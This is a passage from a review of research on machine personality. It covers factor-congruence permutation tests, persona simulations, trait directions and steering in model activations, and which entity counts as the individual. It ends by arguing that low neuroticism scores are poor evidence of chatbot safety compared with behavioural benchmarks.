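φ = (.40 + .42 + .42 + .40) / 1.74 = .94

because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Many researchers would accept .94 as evidence that the factor had been replicated. The usual procedure inflates phi further, since analysts first pair each simulated factor with the human factor it most resembles.

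Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, correct for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the item labels in the simulated loadings, so that the loading of one item now belongs to another, pair the factors again, and recalculate phi. They repeat this 500 times to see which values chance alone produces. If *k* of the shuffled values are at least as high as the original one, the *p*-value is

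*p* = (*k* + 1) / 501

They applied the test to 37 models from 2024 to 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered as each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, using profiles with 11 facts such as age, role and sector. The questionnaires covered work and organisational change, not the Big Five. The last column omits models without a usable factor solution.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
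|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .828 | .365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | .859 | .764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .770 | .730 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | .802 | .708 | 20 of 35 |

Work engagement has the highest phi, but the evidence for a match is much stronger for work performance. One model, Nemotron 3 Super, reached .856 on work engagement and was still within the range of chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance values for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors. More likely, the work engagement items correlate so strongly with one another (their overall alpha in people is .93) that shuffling replaces one high loading with another. The work performance questionnaire includes counterproductive behaviour items, which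 form a more distinct group.

The Big Five should behave more like work performance. If 20 items divide evenly among five factors and each item loads equally on its own factor only, shuffling the items gives an average phi of .20 before the factors are paired again. The .850 in *Beyond Persona Prompting* is therefore probably well above chance, but that is only weak evidence that the loadings are interchangeable with human ones. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) sets out a stricter comparison that also covers the correlations between factors and tests whether people and simulated respondents use the answer scale in the same way.

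### Knowing how traits go together

A novelist could fill in a personality questionnaire for each of 300 characters. If five factors emerged from the answers, they would show that the novelist knows how traits go together in people. They would reveal nothing about the novelist's own personality, since a shy novelist could produce the same factors as an outgoing one.

There is good evidence that models have this kind of knowledge. In the Lithuanian study, the best model scored .81 on an overall measure of similarity to human data. A statistical generator fitted to the answers of 163 other employees scored .82, and the real answers of the 100 simulated people scored .89. The generator had learned the correlations from real answers to the same questionnaires, whereas the models were given only demographic profiles, so they must have learned something in training about how such answers go together.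 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė nevertheless see this as a poor result for the models, since a formula with no understanding of language did as well. The models also exaggerated how closely the answers are related. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor accounted, on average, for more of the shared variance in their answers than in people's.

The characters' traits also carry over from one model to another. Mercer and colleagues gave their GPT-4 biographies to other models along with a HEXACO questionnaire, and compared the scores with GPT-4's adjective ratings. The absolute correlations averaged .77 for GPT-4, .75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and .71 for Phi-4, but only .22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. If replacing the model hardly changes which characters score high, the differences between characters come mainly from the biographies.

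A population needs members in definite proportions. When a language model answers as many people, the researcher's prompts set those proportions, so the factors can change while the model stays the same. GPT-4's answers had no honesty-humility factor when it played professionals, but they did when it played a census population. This is a problem for the view that a model has no self apart from the characters it can play, and that the structure across those characters is therefore its personality. Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a model resembles an individual or a population. Without personas, repeated runs of GPT-4 produced no clear set of human-like factors.

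The model's own contribution may be easier to see in features that all its characters share. When Petrov and colleagues used demographic profiles, the answers of both GPT models leaned towards the desirable end of every trait. The simulations were least accurate for people who were disagreeable, disorganised, introverted or anxious. Factor analysis would not detect a shift that was the same for every character.

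## Trait dimensions in what a model has learned about personality words

To play an anxious or a generous character, a language model must have learned how words like "anxious" and "generous" relate to behaviour and to one another. Researchers can study this knowledge in the probabilities the model gives to trait words, in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and in its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Unlike the within-model structure in earlier sections, this structure doesn't concern how the model's own answers vary. It only partly matches the Big Five. One study recovered three of the five traits well, another found all five in stories that GPT-4 had written to differ in exactly those traits, and a third found two broader dimensions.

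### Adjectives without respondents

Cutler and Condon's method applies the factor analysis of a lexical study to a language model. The model represents each adjective as a long list of numbers, its embedding, and two adjectives are similar if their lists correlate. The table for the factor analysis has one column per adjective, as in a survey, but its rows are features of the model instead of respondents.

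Cutler and Condon compared the model's factors for 435 adjectives with those from people's ratings of themselves and others. The first three unrotated factors had congruences of .89, .79 and .79, while neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The two lower values fall just below the most lenient of the usual cut-offs, so the match is fairly loose. The factors did hold up across different models and sets of adjectives, including a list of 18,000 that would be too long for people to rate.

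Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, grouped the embeddings of 2,818 adjectives using K-means, which assigns each word to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. The six resulting clusters did not resemble the Big Five. The most coherent one contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning. When Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, a personality questionnaire, into five clusters, four matched Big Five traits, but none matched extraversion.

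K-means probably explains part of this failure. In a factor analysis, "talkative" and "quiet" can define one factor with opposite loadings. K-means has no negative membership, so it must put the two words either in the same cluster or in unrelated ones. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable, though other clustering methods gave them similar results. They also conclude that the Big Five organise the IPIP items better than their own clusters do, but the scores are nearly equal (.312 against .308 and .297).

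### From 208 stories to five components

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, used word probabilities instead of embeddings. Their main analysis, with the base model Llama 3.1 70B, had five steps:

1. They took 208 personal stories and, after each one, asked the model for a single adjective describing the author's personality.
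2. They recorded the log-probability of each of Goldberg's 100 trait adjectives as the answer, adding up the values for adjectives that consist of several tokens.
3. They arranged the results in a table with 208 rows and 100 columns and subtracted each column's average, because some words are more common whatever the story. "Introverted" had an average log-probability of −5.7, or about 1 in 300, and "unenvious" had −20.0, or about 1 in 500 million.
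4. They split the table by singular value decomposition, X = UΣV′. V contains the adjectives' loadings on each component, U contains the stories' positions, and Σ contains the singular values σ*ₖ*, which show how large each component is.
5. They matched the components to the Big Five by looking at the adjectives with the most extreme loadings and at how well each component sorted the stories by their authors' traits.

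The share of variance in the first five components was

(σ₁² + … + σ₅²) / Σ*ₖ* σ*ₖ*² = .743

and the singular values dropped clearly after the fifth. The table shows how well each component fits its trait. The third column is a count from the loadings that Suh and colleagues publish.

| Component | Matched trait | Adjectives for that trait among the 20 most extreme | Stories sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
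| 1 | Extraversion | 12 | 90% |
| 2 | Openness | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | Agreeableness | 11 | 82% |
| 4 | Neuroticism | 7 | 73% |
| 5 | Conscientiousness | 10 | 80% |

Each trait has 20 of the 100 adjectives, so random loadings would put about four of a trait's adjectives among the 20 most extreme. The openness component has no more openness adjectives than that in its top 20, and nine of the 20 belong to extraversion. It still sorts the stories by openness fairly well, which suggests that it mixes the two traits. Such mixing is common in unrotated components, and rotation might have separated the traits.

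The more serious problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories for an earlier study, from prompts that set each author high or low on each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations. The result is therefore circular in the same way as results from persona prompts that state Big Five traits, and neither the 74.3 per cent nor the drop after the fifth component shows that Llama organises personality in five dimensions.

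The study is better evidence that models can infer traits from a story that never names them. A regression on the 100 log-probabilities identified 91 per cent of the authors' traits correctly, compared with 70 per cent when researchers asked GPT-4 directly. Base models did slightly better than their instruction-tuned versions in all four Llama pairs, although the published figures for one instruction-tuned model are identical to those for an unrelated model, probably because of a copying error. Models seem to acquire this knowledge by learning to predict text, before instruction tuning.

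### Trait directions and human judgements

Two studies from late 2026 compare a model's activations with human data. Both start by finding a direction for each trait. The researchers have the model respond in a way typical of a high level of the trait, then of a low level, and subtract the average activations:

**v** = mean(**h** | high) − mean(**h** | low)

If two traits have similar directions, the model represents the change from low to high similarly for both.

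Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared how 385 traits relate to one another in human ratings and in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each trait was a pair of opposites, such as warm–cold. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters. Two traits correlate in these data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The researchers listed the correlation for each of the 73,920 pairs of traits, once from the ratings and once from the model's directions, and then correlated the two lists. This Mantel correlation was .77, and it was .71 after they removed pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

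Part of this agreement could come from the prompts, which told the model to act as a character whom the volunteers had rated especially high or low on the trait. The researchers chose five characters for each end of 385 traits, but they reused many of them, so the 3,850 choices included only 877 different characters. Traits that people rate alike would often share characters, which would make their directions more alike. Geng and colleagues also tested prompts without character names on 220 of the traits. The correlation was .64, compared with .78 when the prompts named characters, so shared characters cannot explain most of the match.

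The model's directions had two main dimensions, not five. The first accounted for 37 per cent of the variance and ran from ignorant, lazy and shallow to knowledgeable, diligent and deep. The second accounted for 22 per cent and ran from cold and vengeful to warm and forgiving. No other dimension reached 10 per cent. These two dimensions resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 when people judged how trait words go together. The model's first dimension combines diligence, which is part of conscientiousness, with depth, which is part of openness in Goldberg's set of adjectives. Five narrower dimensions could still exist within this structure.

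*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared 14 models with 272 Taiwanese students. The students had completed seven questionnaires with 16 scales, covering empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction as well as the Big Five. To find a scale's direction in a model's activations, the researchers gave the model a complete set of answers, with that scale at its maximum or minimum and all other answers random. They then asked the model open-ended questions and recorded its activations.

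The similarities between the 16 directions matched the students' correlations best in the larger instruction-tuned models. The Mantel correlation was .66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, .42 for Qwen 2.5 7B and .37 for Llama 3 8B, and it did not exceed .14 in any base model. Controlling for similar wording hardly changed the results, so wording does not explain the match. But only ten of the 120 pairs of scales are pairs of Big Five traits, and the questionnaire measured each of those traits with two items. The study therefore shows that the models represent relations among many psychological scales, but it did not test whether items form five groups.

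The weak result for base models seems to conflict with the findings of Suh and colleagues. However, Hsu and colleagues could predict the students' scores from activations in base models too. In the two pairs of base and instruction-tuned models they compared, the correlations between the predicted scores matched the human pattern about equally well (.82 for both base models, .83 and .84 for the instruction-tuned ones). The researchers had trained these predictions on the students' answers, which makes a match easier to obtain. Base models may arrange the same information differently, or they may be worse at maintaining a described personality while answering open-ended questions.

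### Steering with a trait direction

A match with human data does not show that the model uses these directions when it answers. Geng and colleagues did not test this, and Hsu and colleagues call their own interventions exploratory. The usual test is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is working:

**h** → **h** + α**v**

A positive α should raise the trait and a negative one should lower it.

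In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered the IPIP-50 as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explained each answer. The researchers then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, had it respond to ten unrelated requests in character, and used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score.

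They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting the regression. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different scores, so the regression had at most 41 data points for several thousand coefficients, and a good fit was almost guaranteed. A test on new material is more informative, and there the directions clearly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end.

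To test steering, the researchers showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and had it pick the five that suited it best. Changing α moved its choices from one extreme to the other. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended replies, although the researchers judged these only by inspection. A direction that changes questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on ordinary conversation.

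### Whether the other traits stay the same

Frising and Balcells describe their five directions as nearly perpendicular. This does not by itself show that the five traits are independent, because we would expect unrelated or noisy directions in a space with many dimensions to be nearly perpendicular too. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is .011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B's activations.

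*PERSONA* (2026) describes separate vectors for the high and low ends of all five traits and calls them orthogonal. If the two ends of a single trait were also orthogonal, extraversion and introversion would be separate dimensions instead of opposites.

Perpendicular directions guarantee independent control only under a further assumption. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, assume that a trait's expression changes in proportion to movement along that trait's own direction, apart from a small error. If **u***ᵢ* and **u***ⱼ* are directions of length 1, steering trait *i* by α then changes trait *j* by

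Δ*ⱼ* ≈ *aⱼ* α (**u***ᵢ* · **u***ⱼ*)

where *aⱼ* is how strongly trait *j* responds. The change is zero for perpendicular directions. If the product of the two directions is −.5, steering one trait upwards lowers the other half as much as steering it directly downwards would. The assumption can fail because the direction that best reveals a trait need not be the one that most affects behaviour.

The best evidence on side effects comes from changing a model's weights. *Personality Vector* (2025) controls personality by merging the weights of different models. *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses low-rank adapters, small sets of trained changes that researchers can add to the original weights. With adapters for two traits, the new weights are

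W′ = W + *s*₁ΔW₁ + *s*₂ΔW₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ set the strength of each change. The researchers trained adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait and tested them in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each trait mostly rose or fell steadily with the strength of its adapter, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up.

Each adapter changed its target trait more than the other four, but the effects were not fully independent. The training material also instructed the model to keep the other four traits unchanged, so some of the independence was a goal of the training rather than a finding about the model. A control adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged still made Llama 3.1 8B apologise for correct answers almost as often as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

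Strong changes can also harm a model's other abilities. *Persona Cartography* reports preserved performance only at moderate strengths. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, Courtis and Hu (2026) steer combinations of internal features and search for settings that balance trait expression against performance on other tasks.

The number of directions depends on how many traits researchers look for, so controlling five traits does not show that there are five dimensions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) studies 19 traits, including the Big Five and others such as "sarcastic" and "somber", and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracts directions for 240 traits. The same limit applies to the features that Zhang and colleagues found for each trait.

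### Directions and default behaviour

A trait direction can help describe how a model behaves by default. Ma and colleagues measure where the model's activations under a neutral prompt fall between those for the low and high ends of a trait. If the neutral activations lie 70 per cent of the way from low to high, and a second model rates the trait at 10 out of 100 in the low responses and 90 in the high ones, the default score is 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 66. Ma and colleagues found these scores more stable than questionnaire results when they changed the wording. But the score gives only the level of a trait and doesn't show whether the model's behaviour varies along that direction.

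The difference is easy to state mathematically. Let **C** be the covariance matrix of a model's activations across many ordinary conversations, without personas or steering. The model's positions on two trait directions then have the covariance

Cov(*i*, *j*) = **v***ᵢ*′**C****v***ⱼ*

whereas the similarity of the directions themselves depends only on **v***ᵢ*′**v***ⱼ*. The two give the same pattern if activations vary equally and independently in all directions, but there is no reason to expect that.

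Suppose the directions for agreeableness and conscientiousness are perpendicular, and a model's positions along them in three conversations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The traits correlate perfectly, so the model's behaviour varies along one dimension even though the map has two dimensions. If its position is (2, 2) in every conversation, there is no variation to analyse, but steering could still move it along either direction.

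Frising and Balcells found that the directions in which activations varied most were almost perpendicular to their trait directions, and that steering along these high-variance directions did not reliably change the model's choices. Much of the variation therefore had little to do with the Big Five, even when the model was playing characters with very different personalities. None of these studies measured how positions on the five trait directions vary together when a model speaks as itself.

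*Persona Cartography* comes closer with a separate analysis that does not start from the Big Five. The researchers generated 2,500 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users of 25 types, added 72 forced-choice questions to each conversation, and factor-analysed the answers. They found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These factors appeared only partly in other models. The model had no assigned persona, so this is within-model structure, and it does not look like the Big Five. However, a different set of questions or mix of simulated users could produce different factors.

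## What these results allow one to say about machine personality

A model may still be agreeable in some sense even if its behaviour varies in tone and initiative instead of along the Big Five. People who call a model agreeable may be comparing it with another ("model A is more agreeable than model B"), describing how it usually acts ("this model usually acts agreeably") or explaining something it did ("it accepted the criticism because it is agreeable"). Finding a five-factor structure across models would help with the comparison but would not justify the explanation, and the description requires no factors.

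### Comparing, describing and explaining

A researcher can conclude that two models differ only if the measure works the same way for both and the difference is larger than the variation from run to run and prompt to prompt. Comparing trait scores also requires that the behaviours averaged into a trait vary together across models. If models that forgive insults more readily also tend to trust users more, it makes sense to average the two behaviours and call the result agreeableness. Otherwise, the average obscures which behaviour differs between the two models. Comparing a single behaviour, such as how often each model contradicts a user, avoids this problem.

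A description of one model's behaviour does not depend on how other models behave. If a model behaves agreeably in 90 of 100 independent, varied conversations, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate is about 83 to 94 per cent, so it is fair to say that the model is usually agreeable in the kinds of conversation sampled. Such habits need not produce any factors. If a model thanks the user and answers in lists in every conversation, neither habit varies, so the two cannot be correlated.

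Explanations are harder to support. To apply Borsboom's argument to machines, suppose ten developers each use one set of examples to train a model to forgive insults and a separate set to train it to trust users, and richer developers buy more of both. The models that forgive more will also trust more, so a factor analysis across the ten would find something like agreeableness. But the two habits have separate causes inside each model, and removing the first set of examples would leave trust unchanged. No underlying state of agreeableness would have caused any of these models to forgive an insult.

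*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) similarly distinguishes describing a model's character from explaining it. Many users feel that they can recognise a reply as typical of Anthropic's Claude. Loi argues that if people could still do this on unfamiliar tasks, with the name and the familiar phrases removed, the best explanation would be a real disposition to respond in a certain way. Testing whether that disposition has a single cause in the model's activations would require independent predictions and interventions. Loi presents both the disposition and the single cause as hypotheses.

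The controls matter because models are easy to tell apart by superficial features. Kriegmair and Wulff cite a classifier that identified which model had written a text with 97 per cent accuracy, even after paraphrasing. The classifier relied mostly on characteristic phrases and formatting, which a parody could reproduce without sharing any deeper tendency.

Anthropic's persona vectors, which are trait directions like those researchers use for steering, come closest to providing evidence for an explanation. According to Loi, activity along such a direction also helps to predict whether the model is about to express the trait. If the sycophancy direction were active just before a flattering reply, and suppressing it removed the flattery, that would be good reason to say this state caused the reply. Calling the state a lasting trait would require further evidence, since a model could enter it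 in some conversations and not in others. Tekofsky notes in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the traits are evil, sycophancy and hallucination, rather than human personality traits such as extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

### Six characteristics of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues examine whether models' answers to Big Five tests meet six criteria shared by many definitions of human personality. They conclude that the answers fully meet none of them. The table summarises the evidence they cite.

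| Characteristic | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causes | Answers to related items often agree | Answers vary with the test format and may only reproduce patterns in the training text |
| Stability over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | One study found limited stability, and retest correlations are mostly missing |
| Consistency over situations | A fixed network could have a stable core pattern | Scores shift with prompts, assigned personas and conversation partners |
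| Differences between individuals | Some studies found distinct profiles | Most models share one socially desirable profile |
| Relevance to behaviour | Prompted traits change writing, risk-taking and moral choices | Self-reports often fail to predict behaviour |
| Useful summary of behaviour | No supporting evidence cited | Many items make no sense for a model, and models often refuse to answer |

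"Not fully met" is a demanding standard, and human traits would struggle with some of it. For stability, psychologists usually ask whether the people who score highest on a first test also score highest on a second. If respondents' true scores have the variance Var(*θ*) and each test adds an independent error with the variance Var(*e*), the expected retest correlation is

*r* = Var(*θ*) / (Var(*θ*) + Var(*e*))

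The missing retest correlations would not settle whether models are as stable as people, because such correlations also depend on how much respondents differ from one another. If every respondent's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 from test to test, people whose true scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 would have a retest correlation of .84. Models whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 would have one of .31, although each model was as steady as each person. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the fluctuations directly, and found that models fluctuated more than people. This is evidence against human-like stability. But a model's weights do not change with age or experience, so changes in its scores over time must come from chance, the prompt or an update by the developer.

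In assessing whether models are consistent across situations, Zierahn and colleagues include many studies in which a model took on a personality because the prompt told it to. These studies are weak evidence of inconsistency, since an actor who plays a villain on request has not shown an inconsistent character. Harmless changes, such as rewording a question, are a fairer test. Wang and colleagues reworded questionnaire items for both models and people, and found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording. They propose a "distributed" account of machine personality, in which traits depend on the input and are not fixed properties of the model.

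The argument about internal causes is also weaker than it looks, because a tendency that a model learned from human text can still be the model's own, just as a habit that a child learned from its parents is the child's own. The tendency is the model's own if something in the model produces the behaviour across situations, which a questionnaire alone can't show. The objections to the Big Five as a summary are stronger. Five scores describe the differences between models poorly if four of them rise and fall almost together, as Zierahn and colleagues later found across 244 models.

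Some researchers defend the term "synthetic personality". *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) uses it for what Serapio-García and colleagues measured and influenced in 18 models. In *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Gates Cambridge, 2025), Serapio-García calls whether models have a personality "a loaded question". If synthetic personality means only a measurable pattern in a model's output, the term is compatible with most of what Zierahn and colleagues say. The remaining disagreement is about whether the pattern belongs to the model or to the persona prompts that produced most of the variation, and whether it predicts anything outside the questionnaire.

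Other researchers reject human questionnaires but leave open whether models have dispositions of their own. In the title of a 2025 paper, Sühr and colleagues urge researchers to "stop evaluating AI with human tests" and develop tests specific to AI. Zierahn and colleagues also allow that models may have stable characteristics of a different kind, and suggest examining how strictly a model follows instructions, its style, and how readily it adapts. This position fits the evidence best, because the failure of a Big Five questionnaire shows only that one description does not suit the models, and others may do better.

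### Stable differences without the Big Five

Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings provide good evidence of such differences, which they call *machine individuality*. This is the part of the ratings specific to how one model rates one word, and it accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average. Separating it from agreement among the models and from response bias requires a crossed design, in which every model rates every word. The ratings must also be repeated to separate it from noise, so the ten models rated the 107,083 words five times each at a temperature of 1, which produced about 74.9 million usable ratings.

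When the researchers simulated data in which models had no such deviations on particular words, the analysis attributed less than .033 per cent of the variance to them. With more than five million ratings per property, even a trivial effect would stand out from chance, so the size of the share is more informative than its significance. The deviations are also fairly easy to measure. Even if everything except the shared view and the deviations were noise (51.0 per cent of the variance), the average of five ratings would measure the deviations with a reliability of

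16.9 / (16.9 + 51.0/5) = .62

The share varies widely between properties. It was 22.6 per cent for how exciting a word is and 9.7 per cent for how strongly it relates to taste. Response bias was especially large in ratings of how closely a word relates to morality, so comparisons of average morality ratings would partly reflect that bias.

The deviations also form a coherent pattern, since a model's own deviations on the other 13 properties predict those on the fourteenth better than other models' deviations do, explaining 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the model. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. These ratios don't show how good the predictions are, though, because a ratio of 2 could mean 40 per cent of the variance compared with 20, or 4 per cent compared with 2.

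The bias term only captures a shift of all ratings in the same direction, so the deviations can still reflect a model's tendency to use the ends of the scale more than others do. Such a model would rate high words higher and low words lower. If each model stretches the shared ratings by its own factor *s*, with an average of 1 across models, this adds variance to the deviations equal to Var(*s*) times the variance of the shared ratings. The shared ratings account for 32.1 per cent of the variance, so stretching alone could produce the deviations' 16.9 per cent only if *s* had a standard deviation of about .73. A more plausible value of .30 would produce 2.9 per cent. Stretching probably explains some of the individuality but not most of it.

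These differences between models are stable but have no evident connection to the Big Five. They support narrow comparisons, for example that one model associates a word more strongly with men than another does. But a model may rate "knife" as an exciting word and still respond calmly to a user who mentions one. The results therefore don't support Kriegmair and Wulff's suggestion that ratings of so many words effectively reveal how a model would evaluate almost any situation. Kriegmair and Wulff themselves leave open whether the deviations persist when words appear in context.

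Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, studied broader traits in nine models from different developers. In each of 10,256 trials per model, the prompt named two of 144 traits, and the model had to adopt one of them without saying which. A second model then judged from the reply which trait the first had chosen. The researchers used these judgments to rank the traits for each model with the Elo system from chess.

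The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of .763 between models. All nine models ranked traits such as "systematic" and "analytical" highly, and all placed "sycophantic" among their bottom 15. They differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "playful". This pattern is partly a result of using ranks, because a trait with an average rank near the top or bottom has little room to vary. The method also shares a weakness with questionnaires, because the model can see the trait words. A model that avoids the label "sycophantic" when given a choice may still flatter users in conversations where the word doesn't appear.

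### Whose personality it is

Krishna and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The trait "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th in the newer model, and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. The two models' trait rankings correlated at .831, while those of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at .906. By this measure, GPT-5.1 resembles a competitor's model more than it resembles OpenAI's own earlier one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that its personality had become colder. Whether this was a change in one individual or the replacement of one by another depends on whether the individual is ChatGPT or the model behind it.

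*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates that philosophers have proposed for the individual one talks to when talking to a language model. The most obvious is the model, defined by its weights. David Chalmers objects that weights are abstract, do not change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different places, and each computer may handle many conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore identifies the individual with a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation.

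Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting individual. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism, because it makes the characters that users meet mere projections. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses its earlier internal processing. After processing 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from the next token to earlier positions. But these channels could carry the topic of the conversation and nothing resembling a trait, so their number is weak evidence about personality.

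Beckmann and Butlin favour the conversation with one model as a candidate for the individual, but add two candidates that depend on the persona the model has adopted. The first is a stretch of a conversation during which the persona stays the same. The second is everything a model does in that persona, across all its conversations. Both require personas to be distinct and stable regions of a model's activations, and Loi reports that they consider the evidence for this preliminary.

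The choice determines what a factor analysis is about, as the table shows.

| The individual | Variation within it | Variation between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | All its conversations and all the characters it plays | Different models |
| One conversation | Successive replies | Different conversations, even with the same model |
| The assistant character of one model | Conversations in which the model answers as the assistant | Other characters, even in the same model |
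| A product such as ChatGPT | Successive models under the same name | Competing products |

Peereboom and colleagues treated each run of GPT-4 as a new member of a population. This is a mistake if the individual is the model, because the runs are then repeated tests of one respondent. It is correct if the individual is the conversation, although their population then consisted of near-copies that differed mainly by chance. Similarly, differences among a thousand characters played by one model are variation within the model, but they are variation between individuals if each character counts as an individual.

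If the conversation view is right, a study that puts each item in a fresh context gets each of the 300 answers to the IPIP-NEO-300 from a different individual, and no individual completes the questionnaire. Researchers who hold this view would have to present all the items in one conversation and accept that earlier answers may influence later ones.

Researchers can study personality without knowing which of these candidates has a mind, if any does, but they need to choose the unit that matches their claim. For a claim about what users can expect, that unit is usually the assistant character under the prompts and conversations that occur in practice. Within-model structure would then mean how the character's behaviour varies across those conversations, without assigned personas. The four factors in *Persona Cartography* come from an analysis of roughly this kind, whereas repeated runs of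 one questionnaire prompt cover almost none of the relevant variation.

### Reading a low neuroticism score as a sign of safety

Zierahn and colleagues note that people already use personality inventories to compare systems and to inform claims about governance. For example, a company selling a patient chatbot to a hospital, or seeking a regulator's approval for it, might cite a neuroticism score of 2.0 out of 5, well below the human average, as evidence that the chatbot is stable and therefore safe.

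The score hardly distinguishes this chatbot from others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all averaged about 2 in repeated tests, although they are very different models. Suppose that 80 per cent of the chatbots on the market are safe enough for the hospital, and that 95 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones have low scores. The probability that a chatbot with a low score is safe is then

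(.80 × .95) / (.80 × .95 + .20 × .90) = .81

so the score has raised the hospital's confidence from 80 to 81 per cent. The numbers are invented, but any trait that nearly all models share will give a similar result.

The score also measures the wrong thing, because neuroticism items cover worry, tension and sadness, and a chatbot can deny all of these and still recommend a dangerous dose. Low neuroticism could even indicate greater risk, since among the 11 models in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, those that scored lower on neuroticism took more risks in the card game. Persona prompts can also raise or lower trait scores, so a seller could get a low score by adding a few words about calmness to the system prompt.

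The hospital and the regulator would learn more by observing how the chatbot treats users. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides a toolkit for measuring the traits that models exhibit, and Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test for specific helpful and harmful behaviours. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had another model judge the conversations on 809 measures, from supporting a user's learning to protecting privacy. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1 per cent.

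The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in showing helpful behaviour (15.9 points). A buyer can therefore use the comparison to tell models apart, which would not be possible with a neuroticism score that is low for every model. The results are also easy to interpret because each measure names an observable behaviour, but they depend on the judge, which agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of benchmarks, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each measure, so the hospital should look at the measures that matter for its patients rather than the overall rank.

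Detecting rare failures takes many more conversations. ImpactBench has an average of six conversations per model and measure. If a chatbot behaved harmfully in 10 per cent of conversations, the probability that all six would be harmless is .9⁶ = .53. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the hospital would need about 300 independent conversations without a failure.

Those conversations should include distressed and hostile users, because prompts can push a model into a very different persona. The patient would still be using the same product, even if a philosopher might call that persona a different individual. The hospital should also test the exact version it will buy, with the system prompt the seller will use, because an evaluation of one version may reveal little about another with almost the same name. *Feedback Forensics* mentions concerns about an experimental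 version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where it was wordy and often used emojis.
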